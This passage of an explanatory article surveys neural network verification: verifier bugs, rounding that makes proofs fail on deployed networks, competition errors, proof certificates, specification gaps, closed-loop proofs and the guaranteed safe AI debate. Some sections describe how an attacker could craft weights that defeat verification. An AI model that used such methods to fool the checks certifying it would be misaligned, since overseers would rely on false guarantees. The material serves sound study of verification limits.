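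A fifth pilot network had no planted flaw but made 2,742 mistakes on the test requests because its training had left gaps. Opus 5.5 correctly reported that the network deviated from the protocol. The region it described contained only 7 percent of the mistakes, and its edit of 51 parameters corrected 720 of the 2,742. The mistakes were probably scattered over many small regions, which makes them harder to describe than a single ignored rule.

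A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems on small networks, including 138 repairs. It made all 59 repairs for which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 25 of the 79 that the researchers graded on real data the model had not seen. Those 79 included undoing the effects of further training on wrongly labelled photographs. Across the whole benchmark, 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. To find where the model began to fail, the researchers kept making tasks harder, so these rates are a poor guide to typical tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

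The first report provides the best evidence on a natural bug. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, and its documentation warns of this. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the small model's mathematics and allowed it to use Python and up to 50 forward passes. GPT-6 Astra found a direction in the model's internal values associated with the loops and edited 0.016 percent of the weights to counteract it. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 percent.

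The repair was useful and the fault was real, but known methods were well suited to fixing it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the instructions had already mentioned looping as a possible problem. They also show that the edit is equivalent to a form of *activation steering*, an established technique that pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) obtained the same effect with linear programs that took about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights. GPT-6 Astra had spent about eight hours on its version, although Barry could learn from that version.

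The edit helped by reducing looping, without adding any mathematical skill. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3, which rarely loops, accuracy rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent at best.

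## Errors in verifiers and in computer arithmetic

A verifier can "prove" that a repaired network has a property when it does not, for two reasons. The verifier is a program and can have bugs. Most verifiers also assume that the network calculates with unlimited precision, but the computer that runs it rounds almost every result.

### Tests with known answers

Bugs that cause false proofs are hard to find because the correct answers to most verification problems are unknown. VNN-COMP accepts a proof unless another program submits a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed when the counterexample is hard to find.

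Researchers therefore build problems whose answers they know in advance, such as the SAT ReLU networks, which encode 3-SAT puzzles. If a puzzle has a solution, a verifier that reports a proof that it has none must have a bug.

SoundnessBench, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, contains counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, which searches only with PGD, found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Five programs each proved 14 of the specifications, and no program was credited with proving more, so the other 46 probably all have counterexamples.

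Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems in which the label should never change. One of their designs uses pairs of units that cannot both be off. For example, let x range over [−1, 1], and let

h1 = max(0, 0.1 + x)
h2 = max(0, 0.1 − x)

The two sums always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the correct label's score is the larger of h1 and h2, and every other label scores 0, the correct label always scores highest. But each unit can be 0 on its own, so a verifier that bounds them separately can't rule out that both are 0. Adding more pairs of units makes the problem harder without changing the answer.

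α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 specifications, the most of the five verifiers in the study. Marabou reported five violations that don't exist, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. The researchers attribute many of these to numerical tolerances.

To test tolerances, researchers calculated the exact distance at which a network's label first changes, then set the region just inside it. Several verifiers gave false alarms when the radius was 0.999 times that distance. In the example network, the label "high" at (1, 0) survives any change below 0.5, so the equivalent radius is 0.4995, where the network is robust by a margin of only 0.0005.

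The answer key may also contain errors. A mixed-integer solver calculated the exact distances, and such solvers also round. For 22 other problems, which use polynomials instead of ReLUs, the researchers searched for a label change from 50 random starting points and found none, which does not prove that none exists.

A separate test, with regions slightly larger than the exact distance, exposed a more dangerous bug in a popular verifier that the paper does not name. If an image's correct label is A and the other labels are B and C, a counterexample exists when B or C can outscore A somewhere in the region. The verifier checked each label in turn but returned only the last result, so if B could outscore A and C could not, it wrongly reported the network as robust. The bug affected one optional step of the program, and the developers have since fixed it.

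### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026

Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 contest gave answers in the regular track that the organisers marked as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample:

| Program | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 problem sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three other sets (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
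| ACT | 10 | Image distortions (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers don't show how many proofs were false, because a program also loses points if it correctly reports a violation but supplies a bad counterexample or none. Agate's developer found a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which probably explains most of its 955 errors. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors were of each kind. At 150 points each, those errors reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on both sets, although it settled 89 percent of the safeNLP problems correctly.

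ACT checks for false bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the values with the bounds it has computed. If a faulty verifier claimed that y ≤ 1.9 in the example network, running the input (1, 0) would expose the error. But the check can miss a bound that is wrong only at a few inputs.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed small violations of the specification's limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, "y ≤ 2" is true of the example network on the square, and one program could prove it. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another program could refute it with the input (1.00005, 0), which is just outside the square and gives y = 2.0001.

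Since 2026, the submitted input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run it through a single fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the output violates the specification without any tolerance being applied, the counterexample is valid and overrides any proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the input still gets its points, but its answer can't be used against another verifier's proof.

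The organisers kept this small allowance because two correct programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same input. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the verdict on an input very close to the limit can still depend on the software version and the processor.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it has no way to store 2^53 + 1. The computer rounds this to 2^53, and so

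(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

The 32-bit format, which most networks use, reaches the same limit at 2^24, or about 16.8 million. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

A unit in a large network may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors divide such sums among many parallel processes, so the order of addition can differ between machines and sometimes between two runs on the same machine.

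Rounding can also break a property that is true of the mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). Mathematically, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that the formula is monotone would therefore not hold for the program.

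### Proofs about the wrong network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network but unsound for the deployed one. The argument works even for a sum of constants. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right. Every step is exact, so the verifier proves that the result is 1. A computer that adds the same numbers in double precision in the order 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gets 0.

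If the verifier added numbers in the same order as the computer, and rounded its lower limits down and its upper limits up, its interval would contain the computer's result. But this requires knowing the order, and there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too.

Szász and colleagues also built networks that meet their specification in ideal form but violate it when deployed on a particular kind of machine. Every verifier in the study gave wrong results on these networks. To exploit this, an attacker would have to supply the network and know enough about the machine that will run it.

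The danger is much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false robustness guarantees from a program that calculates in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, the search found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and found none for any test image at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

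When he assumed instead that an attacker could choose the weights, the search refuted the guarantees for 24 of 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits and for 7.9 percent of the certified images in CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, since the search could miss others. The altered classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, so a normal test would probably not have exposed them.

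Rounding is therefore a serious concern when the weights come from someone the user doesn't trust. It also matters more with 16-bit arithmetic, which broke some of the language model's repairs to the clinical networks.

### Bounds that include rounding error

A verifier can add a margin for rounding to its bounds. Murray does this with a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. In the example network, y changes by at most 2 for each unit of Euclidean distance, so L = 2. At (1, 0), y is 1 above the threshold for "high", so the label can't change within a distance of 0.5. To cover rounding, the check becomes

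margin > L·ε + E

where E limits the combined effect of rounding at the given input and at any other input within ε. If E were 0.01, the proved radius in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.495.

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the program also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual size of its internal values, which allows a smaller E. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set with 28 measurements per event.

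| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Most of the losses are small, and each check takes only a few milliseconds. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the inputs compared with the change he wanted to certify. The size of the network isn't the cause, because a network with the same design lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

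Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). But the program that issues the guarantees is ordinary Python code that nobody has proved correct. Users also have to trust that their machine rounds as the theory assumes. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, breaks this assumption in 32-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover this case but did not check the extension in Rocq.

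### Verifying the code

Engineers can write the network as a C program and verify that program, including its rounding, instead of adding a margin to the ideal network. General tools for this already exist, and companies use them to find bugs in industrial software.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small programs with known answers. Some of the programs contain a single activation function, and others contain a network of up to 170,000 parameters. For some of the simplest programs, they established the answer by trying every possible input, which is feasible when the input is a single 32-bit number.

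On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no verdict for the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, while verifiers that ignore rounding can handle networks with millions of parameters. The researchers used the tools' settings from a 2024 competition, so newer versions may do better. Most of the tools had already improved considerably after an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023.

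Even a correct verdict depends on assumptions about software and hardware outside the program. Functions such as tanh come from a mathematical library, and different libraries can round them differently. Giving the tools explicit code for these functions removed that uncertainty but barely improved the results. The user still has to trust the compiler that translates the C code into machine instructions and the processor that runs them.

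### Fixed-point arithmetic

Another option is to use *fixed-point* numbers in the deployed network. These are whole-number multiples of a chosen step, such as 0.001. Adding them is the same as adding integers, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total stays within range. Multiplication still involves rounding, but the error is at most a known fraction of the step.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make proofs hold for the deployed network, though they did not test it. Its main drawback is a limited range. A smaller step between representable values reduces rounding errors but also lowers the largest value that can be represented, so engineers may have to rescale or retrain the network. The verifier must also prove that no value goes out of range. Users must trust the verifier and the conversion to fixed point, and they need hardware that performs the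 specified operations exactly.

### Proof certificates

A user doesn't have to trust a large verifier if it supplies a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check. The check can be simple arithmetic, without the long search needed to find the proof.

For the specification "y ≤ 2.5" in the example network, a certificate could list the three cases from branch and bound, with the inequalities that settle each one:

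| Case | Output | Inequalities to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 off | y = h2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both on | y = 2·x1 | Twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, recomputes the output in each case and adds up the inequalities. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the inequalities. The checker would also have caught the bug that ignored all but the last label, because the certificate would have had no valid argument for label B.

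Certificates take time to write and check, and a proof with a million cases needs a million entries. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal. Users would still have to trust the checker and the code that reads the network and the specification. A certificate in exact arithmetic removes the risk of a search bug but does not account for rounding, so the deployed network could still behave differently from the ideal one.

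### TorchLean

Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier, which converts it again. Either conversion can change the network slightly, such as how it pads the edges of an image or which tokens it hides from the attention mechanism. A correct proof about the converted network may then not hold for the original.

In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) describe a system built in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. An engineer defines the network once, in a style similar to that of the machine-learning library PyTorch. TorchLean can then interpret that definition with exact numbers for mathematical proofs, with 32-bit numbers for running the network, or with intervals for computing bounds.

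TorchLean implements interval bound propagation and CROWN. It can also check certificates from outside verifiers against the definition in Lean. Two of its developers, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, also lead the α,β-CROWN team.

A network's definition in TorchLean includes the shape of every table of numbers, so Lean rejects a network with mismatched layers before it runs. But engineers have to write the network in TorchLean or import it, and importing adds another conversion that could go wrong. TorchLean can also verify only the operations it supports.

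Users of TorchLean must trust both the small core of Lean that checks proofs and the definition of each operation. For speed, TorchLean can run networks with graphics-processor code that Lean hasn't verified, which George and colleagues mark as outside the proof. This code could add numbers in a different order from the one in the definition and give a different answer.

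## What a guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A correct proof, even one that accounts for rounding, applies only to the inputs and outputs named in its specification. A user's inputs may fall outside the specification, and its numbers may not capture what the user cares about. A proof about a network also doesn't cover the machine or the people around it.

### Local and global guarantees

Certified accuracy, such as the 66.04 percent for one CIFAR-10 classifier, is only an estimate of how a model will do on new images from the same source. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate doesn't apply to photographs from a different camera or of different subjects.

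A user can also run the verifier on a new photograph. A successful proof shows that the label stays the same for every nearby picture, but not that the label is right, because nobody has supplied the right answer as people did for the test images. For example, the faulty model g = max(0, 2·x1) labels the input (0.3, 1) "low" and provably keeps that label under every change of up to 0.2. The example network gives y = 1.3 for this input, so the right label is "high".

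A *global* property covers a whole operating range instead of the neighbourhood of one input. For the example network, one such property is "whenever x1 ≥ 0.6, the label is high". A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so y is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at least 1.2 in that range. The property covers a fifth of the square, and a user can tell whether it applies to a new input by checking x1.

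Global proofs are feasible mainly for models with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, whose properties cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed.

The aircraft-component estimators have 400 to 800 inputs, and Collins Aerospace specified both robustness and output-range properties for them. Ladner and colleagues describe the robustness problems as local. Each starts from a recorded window of sensor readings and lets 2 to 16 of those readings vary by 5 to 40 percent. The output-range problems cover any readings within stated intervals, and they get harder to solve as the intervals widen.

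A global specification for a classifier can't require local robustness at every input, because the label has to change somewhere. It has to require something else, such as that the classifier never gives a certain label in a certain situation.

### The embedding gap

Every list of pixel values is a picture of some sort, but when sentences are represented as vectors of 30 numbers, most such vectors don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between a region of numbers and the meaning it should represent. They created safeNLP, whose specifications cover boxes around sentence vectors, and measured which sentences those boxes contain.

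The table shows their results for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, using a classifier without robustness training and an incomplete verifier. The last column gives the share of 144,500 automatically altered sentences (for example, with misspellings or changed word order) that fell inside any of the boxes, whether or not the box was proved.

| Boxes | Boxes proved | Altered sentences inside |
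|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% |
| Smallest box around each sentence and its word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box for the whole class, cut back to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.91% |

The smallest boxes were easy to verify but contained almost no sentences. Making a box ten times wider in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10^30, so it contains more sentences but also many more points where the classifier can fail. Shaping the box around real variants works better than widening it evenly. The boxes in the third row have about the same volume as those in the second, yet they contain more sentences, and the verifier proved more of these boxes. With adversarial training inside the boxes and the complete verifier Marabou, the share of word-level boxes proved rose to 45 percent.

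A later experiment counted only the sentences inside proved boxes. At best, these boxes contained 21.65 percent of the altered robot questions and 70.6 percent of the altered medical queries. These figures may overstate how often real users' wording would fall inside, because the same generators produced the sentences used to build the boxes and to test them. The share of sentences covered also closely follows the share of boxes proved, as it would if many of the sentences appeared in both sets.

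The sentences in a box should also share a meaning. Casadio and colleagues checked this by looking for altered sentences from the opposite class in each box. They found at least one in 3 of the 3,400 robot-question boxes, but found none in the 989 medical boxes. One of the sentences they found was "You a chump". If a verifier has proved the box that contains it, the classifier is guaranteed to label that insult as a question about robots.

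A language model wrote some of the rephrasings that define the boxes, and it sometimes changed the meaning, which is probably a larger problem that this count misses. For example, it turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two people each checked 50 of its rephrasings from the robot data. One judged the label wrong for 20 percent and the other for 24 percent, but they often disagreed about which ones, so the rate is uncertain. A box built around a mislabeled rephrasing always contains it, but the check with sentences from the opposite class doesn't count it.

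How much this matters depends on how the classifier is used. Casadio and colleagues propose using the verified classifier to filter messages to a chatbot, sending any that it recognises as asking "Are you a robot?" to a simple rule-based system. A false alarm would then give the user an unnecessary reminder that they are talking to a machine. Missing a real question is the serious mistake, and the proof rules it out only inside the verified boxes. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the 22-million-parameter encoder that turns sentences into vectors. Replacing that encoder could change the vector for every sentence.

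*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gets around the gap by listing the allowed edits. Each text has a finite list of edits that preserve its meaning, such as synonyms, and another of edits that change it, such as adding "not". The encoder should change the text's vector only slightly for every edit on the first list and much more for every edit on the second. Both conditions are needed because an encoder that gave every text the same vector would meet the first but be useless. The certificate is exact, but it covers only the listed edits, and someone has to decide which list each edit belongs on.

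### Specifications built with a generative model

A box around an image has a similar weakness. It includes faint noise that no camera would produce, and excludes ordinary changes such as a tilted digit, which alter many pixels by a lot. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) replaces the box with the pictures that a second network, a *generative model*, can produce from the original image. The specification is

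if x is in S(x̄), then the classifier gives x the label ȳ

where x̄ is the original image, ȳ its correct label and S(x̄) the set of pictures the generator can make from it. In the VNN-COMP problems based on this idea, the generator slants a handwritten digit by an amount that depends on a few numbers. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and treats the two as one network, so it searches over those numbers instead of over pixels.

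The same trick gives a camera-based controller few enough inputs to check a global property. In the taxiing problems, the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that stand for variations in the scene. A generator turns these into an image, and the controller responds to it.

The proof's value in practice then depends on how well the generator imitates reality. Suppose a sensor fault lowers x1 in the example network, starting from the input (1, 0), and a generator trained on last year's data produces drops of up to 0.4. A verifier can prove that the label stays "high" for all of these drops, because y is at least 1.2. If the fault worsens and x1 drops by 0.6, y falls to 0.8 and the label is wrong. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the drops that the generator can produce.

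*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which discusses the same method, acknowledges this dependence and recommends that people check both the changes a generator produces and the counterexamples a verifier finds. It also notes that the classifiers this method can verify are smaller than popular designs such as ResNet.

It can be hard to avoid trusting a network, as another set of VNN-COMP problems shows. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the two distances to agree. If both networks make the same mistake, the property can hold even though the vehicle in the picture is at the wrong distance.

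### From the network to the whole system

A controller's output changes the state of the machine it controls, which changes the controller's next input. *Closed-loop verification* covers this cycle, so it needs a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives a small example in which a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed. A sensor then reports the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. A network takes the current reading r and the previous reading q, and outputs a change in velocity, c. The claim to prove is that the car never leaves the road.

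The network has to satisfy only one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

|c + 2·r − q| < 1.25

This is enough for the following reasons:

1. An ideal controller would output q − 2·r. With exact readings and no further shift in the wind, that would put the car back on the centre line at the next step.
2. The condition lets the network differ from this ideal by less than 1.25, which moves the car by less than 1.25 metres.
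3. The formula uses the current reading twice and the previous one once, so sensor errors add at most 0.75 metres.
4. A new shift in the wind adds at most 1 metre.

The total is below 3 metres, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the condition applies again, and the argument repeats for a journey of any length. A verifier checks the condition on the network, and the proof assistant Agda checks the rest.

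The guarantee applies only when the model's assumptions hold. For example, if the wind shifts by 1.5 in a single step, the car can end up more than 3 metres from the centre, even though the network still satisfies its condition.

The proof also has to connect physical units to the network's inputs. This network takes readings scaled so that −4 to 4 metres becomes 0 to 1, and the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Engineers normally write the requirement separately for the training program, the verifier and the proof assistant, then check by eye that the three versions match. A mistake in the scaling would produce a correct proof of the wrong condition. Daggitt and colleagues use the term embedding gap for this missing connection as well. In their language, also called Vehicle, an engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, and a compiler produces all three versions. Vehicle also stores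 a fingerprint of the verified network, so it can detect when someone has retrained the network and the old proof no longer applies.

*Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (2025), a talk by members of the same group, lists several open problems with the method. The laws of physics are often non-linear, but the verifiers Vehicle relies on accept only linear conditions. Handling requirements that involve probabilities is another open problem.

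When there is no condition like the car's to check, a program can compute all the states a machine might reach after one step, then use that set as the starting point for the next step. Loose bounds are a bigger problem here than in a single run of a network, because each step starts from the loose bounds of the one before. For example, the machine from the section on training has next state 1.2·x + u, with the push u = −0.5·x. If it starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.03 of the target after ten steps. A verifier that bounds 1.2·x and u separately gets a range of −1.7 to 1.7 after one step and about −200 to 200 after ten.

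In aviation, a proof can support an application for approval but can't replace the rest of the evidence. Ladner and colleagues include an explanation from Collins Aerospace that developers of safety-critical functions must use high-assurance design and verification methods to get approval. Checking the trained model is one step, and helps to show that it has no unintended functions. The company's joint study with EASA took the same approach. Other evidence is needed because a proof about the network doesn't cover the whole system. For example, an ACAS Xu network proven never to output "clear of conflict" for an aircraft directly ahead can still be part of a system that fails to prevent a collision, if the turn comes too late or the sensors miss the other aircraft.

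Even if a verifier proved that a sepsis score never falls when a patient's measurements get worse, patients would benefit only if staff took the measurements in time and responded to the alert. Hospitals are harder to model than roads, and nobody has a model of a ward as precise as the four-line description of wind and motion used for the car.

### Worst-case proofs and statistical guarantees

Statistical guarantees avoid some of these problems because they rely only on the model's inputs and outputs. *Conformal prediction*, a widely used method, adds a margin of error to each prediction.

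Suppose engineers have a model that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings, and have set aside 99 bearings whose true remaining life they know. They record how far off each estimate was and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 40 hours, they report every new estimate as plus or minus 40 hours. If a new bearing comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the true value has at least a 90 percent chance of lying within the margin.

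With n past cases and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up. The argument works for a network of any size or accuracy, though an inaccurate network gets a wide margin. The only specification it needs is the correct answers for past cases.

The method requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all 100 would not change how likely the data are. This assumption fails if the airline moves its aircraft to a hotter climate or buys bearings from another supplier. The engineers would keep reporting plus or minus 40 hours, and the method would not detect that the margin was now too small. An attacker who chooses the inputs also breaks the assumption.

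The 90 percent is also an average. If 80 percent of the aircraft fly in mild climates and 20 percent in deserts, the margin could be right every time for the first group and only half the time for the second. A worst-case proof allows no such exceptions inside its region, so it is better suited to protecting against attackers and rare disasters.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Main assumption about the world | What happens when the data change |
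|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness proof | Every input near one given input | None | Still true, but new inputs may lie outside the region |
| Global proof | Every input in a stated range | None | Still true inside the range |
| Closed-loop proof | Every run of the modelled system | The system stays within the model's limits | Can fail if the limits no longer hold |
| Random tests without a failure | The average failure rate | New inputs follow the tested distribution | Can fail without warning |
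| Conformal prediction | The average share of correct margins | New cases are exchangeable with old ones | Can fail without warning |

Engineers can combine a proof with a statistical estimate. For example, they could prove that a controller is safe as long as the wind shifts by no more than a set amount, then use weather records to estimate how often it shifts by more.

A statistical guarantee also depends on what counts as a separate trial. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators edited to remove a concept. One of its checks needs about 138,156 independent trials for 99 percent confidence, but each concept has only 600 written prompts. The method makes up the difference by shifting each prompt's vector about 230 times along a direction associated with the concept.

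The guarantee therefore applies to the neighbourhoods of those 600 prompts. By the 3/n rule, 138,156 independent trials without a failure would limit the failure rate to about 0.002 percent. But only the 600 prompts are independent samples, so the limit on how often new prompts bring the concept back is 0.5 percent. That limit holds only if users write prompts like the ones in the collection.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

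*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the closed-loop approach to general AI systems. It combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. In the car example, the world model is the description of the wind, sensor and motion, and the specification is to stay on the road.

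*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal and names essays or talks by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Dickson's central objection concerns the world model. A proof is about symbols and rules, and nobody has accurate enough rules for most of the physical world. One of the proposal's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only if the risk of harmful use is proven to be below a set limit. Such a proof would need a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body.

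In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown, and the model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

Dickson also wrote that supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the position paper, because a safety specification can contain probabilities. The aim would then be to prove a limit on the risk.

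The car example shows that this reply answers the complaint about zero risk but not the objection about modelling. Suppose the wind shifts by more than 1 in at most one step in a million. Over a trip of 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one such shift is at most 1 percent, so the car stays on the road with a probability of at least 99 percent, which is a useful guarantee even though it allows some risk. But the figure of one in a million has to come from measurements. By the 3/n rule, supporting it would take about three million independent steps without such a shift, and a change in the climate could make it wrong.

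Another option is to make the world model deliberately pessimistic. A model that allows more than can really happen still gives valid proofs, just as loose bounds do for a network. But it may allow so much that no useful system passes. If the car's model let the wind shift by more than 3 in one step, no controller could be proved safe, because the wind could push the car off the road before the controller could respond.

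Commenters on the defence doubted that useful models of this kind exist for the hardest cases. One called the claim "risible". Proving that an AI system won't manipulate people would seem to require a sound approximation of human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone would produce one.

The objection is strongest for biology and human behaviour, where the proposal's supporters have no worked example comparable to the one for the car. It is much weaker for machines whose surroundings can be described by a few well-measured equations. The disagreement is largely about how many of the dangers from advanced AI can be described that way.

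### Cheaper proofs about software

AI has recently made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary programs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had produced computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken people 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification. Galois is a formal-methods company and benefits if customers agree, but the recent results support the claim.

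This helps with the parts of a system that engineers write as ordinary code. Engineers could verify the program that scales a sensor reading, the rule that stops a car when its software has recognised a school bus, or the program that checks a verifier's certificates. Language models could also write proofs like the Agda proof that connects the car's controller to the road. Some critics of guaranteed safe AI support this use. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, broadly favours AI tools that produce verified software, though he doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

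Making proofs easier to produce does less to close the other gaps. Proofs about ordinary software also have limits, and some of Anthropic's cover inputs only up to a set size. A language model can prove that a program matches a description of the wind, but someone still has to measure the wind to check that the description is accurate.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests using a powerful network to discover an algorithm, then having an AI system write that algorithm as ordinary code, with a proof that it meets a specification written by a person. This avoids the need for proofs about large networks. The person needs to trust only a small proof checker, which Tegmark says can be 300 lines of Python. In his group's tests, AI systems succeeded at writing both code and proof for 27 percent of tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, a language designed for verification.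 When they only had to write proofs for existing code, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

The plan suits tasks where engineers can state the goal in equations, such as steering a rocket, one of Tegmark's examples. He conjectures that more capable networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code. The plan doesn't suit tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a closed freeway lane.
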